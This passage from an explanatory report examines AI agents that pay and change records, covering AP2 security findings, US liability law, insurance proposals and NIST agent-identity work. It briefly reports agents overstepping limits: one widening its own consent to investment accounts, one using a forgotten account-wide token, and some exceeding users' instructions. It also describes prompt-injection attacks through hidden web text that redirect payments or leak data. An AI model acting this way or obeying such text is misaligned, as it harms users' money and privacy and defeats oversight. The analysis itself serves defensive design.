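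In a second attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. This was partly an access-control fault in the researchers' system, which let a model decide whose data to release. The current specification requires ordinary code to make all such checks. The tests were also small and used an older model. In addition, the user would normally see the basket before paying.

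AP2's designers accept the basic criticism. Their documentation assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. They argue that the conditions limit the damage. A manipulated agent might choose a worse shoe, but it could not spend more than $120 or buy from a shop outside the list.

This is a good answer if the manipulation happens after the customer has signed. But the agent also drafts the conditions. If it reads a malicious web page first, it might add the attacker's shop to the list or raise the maximum to $180, and the customer would have to notice the change on the approval screen. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, include this kind of attack among 48 threats to version 0.2. They also point out that the merchant on the list may be a marketplace, in which case the customer has approved it without knowing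 which seller will supply the shoes.

Aviv and colleagues rated eight of the threats as high risk and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system. That count depends heavily on judgement. They scored the threat of poisoning what the agent reads before signing at 7.2 out of 10, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. The score combines a standard severity rating with ten factors specific to agents, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Lowering one factor by half a point would reduce the score to 6.9, which counts as medium risk.

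*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in the sample code for version 0.2. In one, a merchant's server answered business requests from a program that had not identified itself. Developers are not supposed to run sample code with real money, but many will copy it. The paper attributes three of the vulnerabilities to the specification, including a failure to enforce limits on the payee. The payee finding is hard to reconcile with the current specification, which requires payment companies to check any list of permitted payees in a mandate, although a mandate does not have to contain one.

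Jiang and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of messages in which every step follows the rules but the overall result is wrong. They examined AP2, ACP and two protocols for paying over the web, x402 and MPP, and found 40 previously undocumented problems. In one x402 case, a server delivers what the customer bought while the payment is still pending on a blockchain. The network then reverses the payment, and the seller loses the goods. The x402 rules recommend waiting for confirmation but do not require it.

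These findings mostly concern models of the written rules, and a careful seller could prevent some of the problems with extra checks. Jiang and colleagues confirmed ten of the findings with working attacks or tests of the protocols' code and data formats. They reported their findings to the developers, who were still investigating or fixing several in September 2026.

### Use by late 2026

The protocol with the clearest evidence of use is x402, which lets programs pay for things like data and API calls. A server replies to a request with a price, and the program sends the request again with a signed payment. Jiang and colleagues note that x402 reported more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. That is over twice the monthly number of open banking payments in the UK, but the figure does not show how much money changed hands or how many people were responsible for the payments.

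AP2 is at a much earlier stage. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment, and the sample agents in AP2's documentation use simulated payment companies. Google has since handed further work on the specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for passwordless sign-in. Shoppers can already buy from some merchants inside Google's AI Mode and Gemini, but those purchases run on the Universal Commerce Protocol, the related shopping standard. AP2 is an optional addition to that protocol for agents that buy while the user is away.

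## US payment law when an agent exceeds its instructions

In the United States, a customer may not get her money back from her bank even if a signed mandate proves that her agent broke her conditions. If she gave the agent the means to pay from her account, federal law may treat a payment as authorised even though it went beyond what she allowed. The outcome also depends on whether the agent used a debit or credit card.

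### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. When a thief makes the payment, the bank bears most of the loss. According to *Agentic AI Payments*, a January 2026 white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, the customer can lose at most $50 if she reports the problem within two days of discovering it, and $500 if she takes longer but reports it within 60 days. After 60 days, the limits don't apply to further losses.

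If a US bank says a customer authorised a payment, the bank has to prove it. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explain that the bank also cannot make a customer pay more for being careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. European law is harsher on careless customers, but it makes the bank refund them before it investigates, whereas a US bank can investigate first.

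The protection has a large exception for people the customer has trusted with her account. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if it was "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and she received no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone who "was furnished the access device to the consumer's account by the consumer", where an access device is a "card, code, or other means of access". If she gives the device to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, "who exceeds the authority given", the official commentary makes her "fully liable for the transfers" until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them.

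If a bank customer lends her brother her debit card to buy $60 of groceries and he spends $600, the bank owes her nothing. This is reasonable, because she chose to trust him with the card and the bank could not have known what she told him.

If the exception also covers AI agents, her losses depend heavily on when she notifies her bank. Suppose an agent starts sending wrong payments at 9:00 and she tells her bank at 9:20 that the agent may no longer use her account. She bears the loss from payments made before 9:20, which could be many, and the bank bears most or all of the loss from later ones. Deleting the agent's app is not enough, because the notice has to reach the bank.

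### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as another person's use of the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and without benefit to the cardholder.

Actual authority comes from what the cardholder told the agent. Implied authority covers what the job normally requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority comes from the cardholder's own conduct. If that conduct gives a shop good reason to think that someone is allowed to use her card, the purchase can bind her even if she privately set a lower limit. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 note from the law firm Goodwin, argues that this standard is broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

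The benefit test can also defeat a claim. In a 2001 Connecticut case cited by the Consumer Bankers Association, a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a second user on his card account. He could not claim that the use was unauthorised, because he had benefited from it.

A credit card therefore does not protect a buyer much better than a debit card when the dispute is about an agent's authority. But Regulation Z also lets a credit card buyer dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, without having to show that anyone lacked authority. Goodwin notes that in practice the shop bears the loss in these disputes.

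Both regulations protect consumers, and a business that lets an agent send bank transfers has less protection. Under state commercial law, the business is generally bound by a payment, even one nobody authorised, if it and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

### Three ways to lose money on an office chair

Suppose a customer gives an agent her card number and asks it to buy one office chair for up to $300. She could lose $900 in any of these ways:

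| What happens | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request and orders three chairs | She probably bears the loss | Probably authorised, but she can try to reject the extra chairs |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a fake shop | Unsettled | Authority is unsettled, but she can dispute the charge when no chair arrives |
| A thief copies her card number from the agent company's systems and spends $900 | The bank pays, except for up to $50 or $500 if she reports it in time | The card issuer pays, except for up to $50 |

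The major card networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, so cardholders usually do not owe even the $50. The promise does not cover a payment that counts as authorised.

When the agent misreads the request, the debit card customer is in much the same position as the woman who lent her brother a card. She may be able to return two chairs under the shop's policy, but Regulation E gives her no right to reject them. With a credit card, she can argue that she never accepted them. That argument is hard on the shop, which delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Goodwin also warns that buyers who simply dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to call it a failure of acceptance or delivery.

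An agent can follow every instruction and still buy something useless. Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's conditions but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. But a human assistant might have made the same booking, and it would be odd to call that unauthorised.

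Prompt injection is the hardest of the three cases. The CFPB treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and uses the mobile wallet on it. An attacker who takes over an agent has arguably done the same thing. The bank could reply that the attacker never had the card number but tricked the agent that had it into misusing it. On that view, the agent is like a co-worker who falls for a scam while holding the customer's card, and the customer bears the loss.

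The hacked phone seems the closer comparison when the hidden text sets the payee and the amount. It fits less well if the text only leads the agent to pick one real shop's chair over another's, because the agent still makes the choice and the customer still gets a chair.

The law is much clearer on theft. In one CFPB example, a customer shares her account details with a company, and a fraudster hacks the company and uses them to make a payment. The payment is unauthorised even though she shared the details voluntarily, because she did not give them to the fraudster.

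The customer's rights may therefore depend on whether an attacker copied her credentials or got the agent to use them. The bank's records could look the same in both cases. The bank bears the burden of proof, but if it sees the agent's usual token, it may well conclude that the agent made the payment and refuse her claim.

### Is software a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and an AI agent is neither. A customer could therefore argue that the exception does not apply because she gave her card number to software, not to a person. But she is protected only if the transfer was unauthorised, which requires that a person other than her initiated it. If the software is not a person and nobody else was involved, a court might still rule against her on the ground that she made the payment herself with a faulty tool.

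If a company operates the agent, the court could also treat the company as the person who received her card number, in which case the exception would apply after all.

The consumer may have a better argument about the access device, which the CFPB's definition limits to something "that may be used by the consumer" to start transfers. Her card number and bank password clearly qualify. But she never sees and cannot use a card token tied to one agent or an OAuth token that the bank sends straight to an app. If such a token is not an access device, she has not furnished one. The question would then be whether the company operating the agent had actual authority for a $900 payment, and a signed AP2 mandate with a $300 limit would be good evidence that it did not.

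This argument is untested. A bank would answer that she gave the agent a means of access when she approved the connection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that sharing API keys with an agent may count as furnishing an access device. If her argument succeeded, narrow tokens would improve her legal position as well as limit the damage.

An agent's company may also have duties under Regulation E if it supplies its own payment wallet. The regulation counts a company as a "financial institution", even if it is not a bank, when it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. Financial institutions generally have to investigate errors that customers report.

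It is also unclear whether software can be an agent in the older legal sense. A human agent owes the customer loyalty and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that an AI agent that owes no such duty may be free to favour a shop that pays its maker a commission, unless this counts as an unfair or deceptive practice. However, most states have a law under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed it, which helps the shop hold the customer to the purchase.

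### Whether existing law is enough

Goodwin considers the division of risk between customers and banks largely settled. A customer who gives her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. On this view, courts will still have to decide claims against the agent's provider case by case. This is persuasive when the agent misreads an order, but less so for prompt injection, where someone else is controlling the agent.

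The Consumer Bankers Association finds the law less certain. Its paper is based on a two-day meeting in autumn 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The association warns that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but also that banks may have to refund many disputed payments that fall outside the exception. Only a small minority at the meeting wanted new legislation. Others thought it was too early, because rules written for hypothetical problems might stifle useful products.

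The paper suggests private rules that would bind agent developers, shops and banks, as card networks' rules bind their members today. The networks' zero-liability promises, which go further than the law requires, are a good precedent, but merchants' fees help pay for them. Newer payment systems such as x402 may be cheaper because they offer less protection, and an agent told to find the lowest price might choose one.

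People at the meeting also suggested licensing AI providers and requiring them to post bonds against customers' losses. This could be expensive for small companies. The paper estimates that a money transmitter can spend more than $1 million and two years getting licences in 49 states.

The best argument for new rules is that the commentary was written with family members and co-workers in mind. A customer can judge whether to trust her brother and can ask him for the $540, but she cannot inspect an AI agent, and its maker's terms may send her to arbitration over a sum too small to be worth the trouble. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

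Making an agent's provider liable when the agent exceeds its instructions would put the cost on the company best able to fix the fault. This rule works well for a recorded limit, such as $300 for a chair, but badly for a vague request like "find me a nice chair". A law could make providers liable only for breaking explicit limits. Providers might then avoid recording any limits, so the law would also have to require them to offer some.

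### Banks rewrite their terms

Banks are setting their own terms for AI agents while the law remains unsettled. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported in October that some were already changing their terms to ban personal agents. From 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms instead make customers responsible for what their agents do in their accounts, including mistakes, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). The bank's notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, presents the change as a clarification.

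That may be accurate for an agent that misreads a request. But a contract cannot take away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the CFPB considers any attempt to do so a violation. If a thief steals the agent's credentials, the customer keeps her protection whatever the terms say. The same is true of prompt injection if a court decides that such payments are unauthorised.

Colliander adds that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Customers may have more legal protection when they use these assistants. If a bank's assistant sends $900 instead of $300, the bank can hardly argue that the customer gave her access device to an outsider, and it may have to correct the payment as its own error. The law could therefore give banks an advantage over independent agents even if the banks' assistants make just as many mistakes.

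No court seems to have decided who bears the loss when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. *The Next AI Frontier*, a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the law of agency to autonomous AI. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, a Law360 article on banks' efforts to keep agents out of customers' accounts, reported that lawyers were still predicting litigation.

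Regulators have also not settled who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. The CFPB's answers about hacked phones and stolen details date from 2021 and do not mention AI agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned firms in December 2025 about agents that act beyond the user's intended authority, but its warning does not determine who pays. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 7 December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for their agents.

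### Collateral and insurance for agents' losses

A proposal from April 2026 would compensate users without first settling these legal questions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes it as the work of researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs. Their paper, *Quantifying Trust* (2026), sets out an open-source "Agentic Risk Standard" with three kinds of protection:

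| Protection | Who puts up the money | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The user's fee goes into a locked account | The agent's provider gets the fee only after someone verifies the work |
| Collateral | The provider, before its agent can touch the user's money | A user's claim succeeds |
| Underwriting (optional) | An outside company, in return for a premium | The agent fails in a way the underwriter agreed to cover |

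Escrow is enough for a job like making a slide deck, where the user mainly risks the fee, but not when an agent handles the user's savings. In Lichtenberg's example, a user asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and it loses the money on a bet with borrowed funds. Returning a $20 fee would cover little of her loss. With $2,000 of collateral and an underwriter covering the other $8,000, she could recover the full $10,000.

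Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research says that this makes the user's protection "deterministic, not probabilistic". That is true only if the user's claim succeeds and the underwriter can pay. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent failed. A bet with borrowed money is an obvious failure, but a user who regrets a poor exchange rate might also file a claim, and the parties would again dispute what the user had asked for.

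The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main difficulty. If one job in 1,000 loses the full $10,000, the premium has to be at least $10 a job. But suppose the underwriter has seen only 250 jobs, all without a loss. By the rule of three, the true loss rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Covering that rate would require a premium of $120, more than most people would pay to exchange currency.

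Unlike car crashes, these losses may also happen to many customers at once. One poisoned web page or faulty model update could affect 5,000 users in an afternoon, and at $10,000 each the underwriter would owe up to $50 million.

The standard is also voluntary, and underwriting is optional even for providers that adopt it, whereas European law requires payment initiators to have insurance or a comparable guarantee. Careful providers may adopt the standard to attract customers, but those most likely to lose a customer's money have the least reason to, since they would have to post collateral and pay the highest premiums.

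## What the cases share, where they differ, and what suits AI agents

Insurance can spread the cost of a wrong write, but it doesn't stop one. Hospitals, banks and payment companies have tried several ways of doing that, and their rules differ from the question of who may write to the question of who pays:

| | Health records (US) | European open banking | Standing permissions (UK) | Agent payments (US law and AP2) |
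|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Software that the hospital or its record vendor admits | Any licensed initiator the customer chooses, by instructing her bank | A licensed initiator with the customer's consent | Any agent with her card details, a payment token or a signed mandate |
| Unit of permission | A type of entry and an operation, such as adding measurements | One payment of a fixed amount to a fixed payee | Payments up to set limits, usually to a fixed payee | A purchase that meets signed conditions; with a bare card number, anything the card can buy |
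| Check at the moment of writing | Token, scope and the user's own rights; sometimes a clinician's signature | Two proofs of identity and a code tied to amount and payee | The bank compares the payment with the limits | With a mandate, signatures, price and any listed shops or products |
| How to reverse a write | Staff correct the entry, but treatment already given stands | The bank refunds unauthorised payments | The bank refunds payments outside the limits; the customer asks the payee about the rest | Return the goods or dispute the card charge |
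| Who pays first | The patient bears the harm until a claim succeeds | The customer's bank, usually by the next business day | Her bank outside the limits, the customer inside them | The bank after a theft; probably the customer if her agent overspends on a debit card |
| Who must prove fault | The patient | The bank must show that she authorised the payment; the initiator must show that its part worked | The same, though she has to argue that her limits were too broad | The bank must show that she authorised the payment, but her having given the agent her card may be enough |

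In all four columns, the final check happens outside the AI model, in an institution's software or with a person. All four also let a wrong write through if it stays within the permission. The hospital's server files a husband's blood pressure under his wife's name. The European bank pays a fraudster whose account number the customer approved, the UK bank pays £140 towards a £40 bill, and the shop sends size 8 shoes because the mandate left out the size.

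### Why refunds and limits work for money

A bank can refund a mistaken £240 payment before anyone knows who was at fault, because the refund fully replaces the lost money. When a deleted allergy record leads to a dangerous prescription, a hospital has no equivalent remedy for the injury. The patient may get compensation, but a court first has to decide who was careless and what the injury is worth. Health systems therefore depend more on checks before a write takes effect, such as a clinician's signature.

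Payments also have a size, so a customer can set a monthly limit and a regulator can estimate how much insurance an initiator needs. Some clinical entries contain numbers too, but those numbers don't measure the harm, and a deleted allergy has no number. A rule that no agent may raise a dose by more than 20% would be needlessly strict for many drugs and too loose for digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its effective one. In health care, the workable limits restrict the kind of change an agent may make. In Utah, for example, Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription but not change the dose.

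The institutions' duties also differ. People are free to spend their own money badly, so a European bank must generally carry out a payment its customer has authorised. A patient can't write her own prescription, and the clinician who signs it is responsible for whether it is appropriate. This helps explain why a hospital can refuse an app when a bank would have to accept one.

This contrast has exceptions. A refund requires a solvent company that has agreed to provide it or is legally required to, and a duplicate blood-pressure reading is much easier to undo than a payment to a thief. An institution should therefore base an agent's rules on the particular write. A hospital could use a bank's methods for its billing records, while a bank needs methods closer to a hospital's when an agent changes a customer's address.

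### FDATA's case for adapting existing law

Most North American banks have not built ways for outside companies to write on a customer's behalf, except in individually negotiated partnerships, according to a summary of a July webinar by FDX (2026). The companies that would use such access want more of it. The Financial Data and Technology Association (FDATA, 2026) represents more than two dozen fintech companies and platforms that connect apps to financial accounts. Its July white paper, *Access to Action*, proposes a framework for the United States and Canada that draws on experience in Britain, the EU, Australia and Brazil.

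The framework divides what agents do into reading, instructing and transacting. Looking up a balance is reading, asking a bank to change an address is presumably instructing, and paying a bill is transacting. For each category, FDATA identifies existing rules on data protection, liability and keeping the agent's interests aligned with the customer's. It argues that governments can adapt these rules and do not need a new regime for AI.

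FDATA recommends stronger data rights for consumers, clearer liability for writes, and standing permissions for agents' transactions within suitable limits. It would also apply existing duties of loyalty, care and disclosure in proportion to an agent's discretion. Paying a fixed rent on a fixed day involves almost no discretion, but an agent that picks a savings account has a good deal and might have to disclose a commission from the bank it picked.

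FDATA has an interest in making this argument. The working group behind the paper includes Plaid, MX and Trustly, which would have more to sell if banks had to accept instructions from outside software. Fintech companies would also probably prefer adjustments to current rules over a new licensing system. But the group also includes a bank, EQ Bank, and FDATA's interest doesn't make it wrong, so its argument should be tested against current law.

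European payment law fits AI agents fairly well. PSD2 was written without them in mind, yet lawyers can already say that a company whose agent starts payments needs a licence or a licensed partner. US payment law fits agents less well because it is unclear whether software can be the "person" who starts a payment, and liability for an agent's $900 purchase of office chairs may depend on the answer. Clearer liability rules would help, but banks and fintech companies would each probably want the rules to make the other side liable, so adapting the law means settling the main dispute between them.

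The three categories may also be a poor guide to risk. Changing an account number, which might count as an instruction, can do more damage than a transaction such as a mistaken bill payment, because a wrong account number can divert every later payment.

### What FDX found

FDX's members include both banks and fintech companies, which makes it a useful counterweight. More than 114 million customer accounts connect through APIs that follow its standard, according to FDX's *Call for Input Agentic AI OpenFinance* (2026). The call drew 30 written submissions totaling more than 500 pages. Four of the problems FDX identified make it harder to extend existing rules to agents with write permissions.

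A company with permission to read accounts and move money can let its agent do both under the same credentials. In its April brief, FDX asks how the rules should then treat the two differently. Banks could issue separate tokens for reading and writing, and FDX's July summary lists finer controls to supplement OAuth's coarse scopes. But separate tokens achieve little if one agent holds both, because hidden text in what it reads can still lead it to use the write token.

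An agent's purpose can also shift during use, as when a budgeting assistant starts comparing insurance. Apps with several purposes existed before AI, and some request every scope they might need. With an agent, though, even the developer may not know the purposes in advance. FDATA's sliding scale of duties would be awkward to apply to an agent, because it could pay a fixed bill and choose an investment minutes later.

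Ankit Agarwal of Skyfire, which builds payment systems for agents, said at the July webinar that mandates based on a customer's intent can be "dubious", since meanings blur over a long conversation. Nate Soffio of Prove, an identity company, suggested focusing on the moment when open-ended chat turns into an authorised action. His approach looks more promising for writing data than for reading it. A payment has an amount and a payee that somebody can check at that moment, but an agent that reads a little more each day may never reach an obvious point to stop and ask.

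Agents can also renew or widen their own consent, like the assistant in FDX's example that approved its own access to investment accounts. FDX's brief mentions time limits on delegation and extra authentication for risky actions. Under the UK's standing permissions, an initiator that wants a higher limit already needs a new consent, which the customer must authenticate with her bank, but an agent that can authenticate as the customer would defeat this safeguard.

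Agents that log in with the customer's password bypass scopes, limits and consent records all at once. FDX notes that some large AI companies' products will not log in to a bank and collect transactions, but open-source tools can still do it, and banks report that this traffic is rising. FDX prefers to address this by making the official route work better than sharing a password. If a bank has no API for paying bills, a customer who wants an agent to pay hers has a strong reason to hand over her password.

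This finding supports FDATA's case for wider write access but weakens its case for relying on existing law. Standardised write access would be safer than having agents log in with a password. But existing consent rules were written for a person at the consent screen, and agents can now take that person's place.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Respondents to FDX disagreed about whether agents need their own identity. Some wanted banks to know which agent acted and who ran it, so that they could trace mistakes. Others replied that agents have no independent standing and that contracts and registration already identify the company responsible. Identifying that company is simple when one company builds the whole product, but FDX points out that the model, the software that directs it, the tools it uses and the app the customer sees may come from four different companies.

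The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours separate identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, outlines a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) that would demonstrate how to identify agents, limit their authority, link them to the people they act for, log their actions and track the sources of their data. It also includes a request for public comment on how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

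NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference session. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August that draws on the comments, gives the fullest account of its thinking so far:

- Each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.
- Its tokens should be short-lived, narrow and valid only for their intended recipient, and the agent should have to prove that it holds a secret.
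- Where scopes are too crude, institutions can use Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for describing permissions in more detail.
- When one agent passes a task to another, its authority should shrink. A draft specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to help with this.

An agent like the one at PocketOS would have done less damage under these rules if nobody had left an account-wide token in a file. NIST warns that even an agent with tight limits may find and use forgotten credentials, so an institution has to remove old tokens as well as restrict new ones.

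The post raises concerns about relying on people to approve what agents do. Attackers already send victims one login request after another until they tap "approve", and an agent that constantly asks for access can get its owner into the same habit of approving requests. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as a way to reduce the number of requests. Like an AP2 mandate, such a plan would protect the owner only if she noticed any mistakes in it before approving it.

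NIST has continued to publish, but it has not finished a standard for agents. In September, NIST (2026) completed general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October with the second post in the agent series. The demonstration still appears to be at the planning stage, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's website, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the site's new term for AI.)

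Booth and colleagues also limited the project to agents that organisations run themselves, and postponed work on external agents from untrusted sources. The project therefore covers a hospital's own agent but not the assistant that logs in to a bank with a customer's password. NIST says that consumer agents are harder to deal with and that efforts to give them credentials tied to their users are at an early stage.

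Technology companies have asked for much the same things in a separate NIST inquiry into agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta and Cloudflare among those that want unique credentials, narrow authority and revocation at machine speed. Okta sells identity systems, so it has a commercial interest in these measures. Fast revocation would still help a US customer who may have to bear losses her agent causes until she notifies her bank. It would help more if revoking the agent's access also notified the bank.

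### Illustration: a change of bank details at a benefits agency

In this invented example, a benefits agency pays a claimant £800 on the first of each month. On 20 March, the agency's AI agent receives an email in her name asking it to send future payments to a new account, with a letter from the new bank attached. The email might be from her or from a thief who has broken into her email account, and the letter might contain hidden instructions to change other people's accounts too.

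The agency can start by letting the agent do only one thing, which is to propose a new account for the claimant whose case is open. Health-record scopes are similarly narrow when they let an app add a blood pressure reading but not change a prescription. The agent cannot activate the account or open anyone else's record, so the hidden instructions can at worst produce one false proposal. It also cannot change the claimant's phone number, which stops a thief from first redirecting the agency's security messages to himself. Most people will face almost no extra delay, but a claimant who has changed her bank and her phone number at the same time will have to speak to staff.

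Next, ordinary software texts her at the number already on file and asks her to confirm the change. The text shows the end of the new account number, and her reply can approve only that account. This is a form of dynamic linking, borrowed from European open banking. It stops a thief who controls only her email, but not one who has persuaded her to approve the change, which is how most of the UK's open banking frauds work. She is unlikely to approve a change out of habit, because most people rarely change banks.

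Confirmation excludes people who have lost their phone or changed their number. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 20 are fraudulent, and confirmation stops 18 of those. If 5% of the genuine claimants cannot reply, it will hold up 499 people, or about 28 for each fraud it stops. Staff could call or meet these people instead, which would take about 83 hours a month at ten minutes each. The 18 frauds would have cost at least £14,400, so the staff time is probably worth paying for. If the agency doesn't have the staff, the 499 will have to wait so that 18 other claimants are protected.

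A holding period gives the claimant time to object to a change she did not want. Railway introduced a 48-hour wait for deletions through its API after the PocketOS incident, and hospitals can keep outside data in a holding area. If the agency waited seven days and sent her a letter as well as a text, she might realise that the caller who talked her into approving the change was a fraudster. The request of 20 March would still take effect on the 27th, in time for April's payment, but one made on 28 March would be too late. If she had already closed her old account, the £800 would bounce just as her rent was due, and the agency would need another way to pay her that month.

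These two measures could be dangerous for a woman who has left an abusive partner. If he controls the old account, he receives another £800 during the holding period, and he can learn what she is doing from a text to a phone they share. She needs to be able to skip both steps by proving her identity in person. Thieves may try this route too, but they would have to show their faces at an office.

The agency also needs a provenance record, like the one health systems keep of who entered each item in a chart. Its server should record the email, both accounts, the confirmation, and the agent's identity and software version. The agent should not write this record itself, because a model's report of its own mistakes is poor evidence. If one version of the software had misread account numbers, staff could use the record to find every affected claimant before the next payment, though it would not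 stop the first wrong change. Keeping the record causes no delay, but the agency has to store and protect more sensitive information.

To reverse a change, the agency can keep the old account on file and restore it quickly, much as a hospital corrects a wrong entry. This would keep May's payment from the thief, but it would not recover April's. The abusive partner could also ask for a reversal, so staff should check who is asking. That check might take a day or two, and staff could hold the next payment in the meantime so that it goes to neither account.

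The agency should be named as responsible for replacing April's £800, as a customer's bank is under PSD2, and should send the claimant the money by the end of the next working day. It can then try to recover the money from the thief or, if the agent was at fault, from the company that supplied the agent. The claimant would not have to miss her rent while that was being settled. The agency would sometimes pay twice because someone lied, so it would want the power to withhold a replacement when it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. If it used that power too freely, honest people with unusual stories would go without money.

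Few of the agency's records would need all six measures. For appointments, a narrow operation, a provenance record and easy reversal should normally be enough, because staff can move an appointment back if the agent puts it on the wrong day. If claimants had to confirm every new appointment by text, they would just learn to approve the agency's messages, including the one about their bank account, without reading them.
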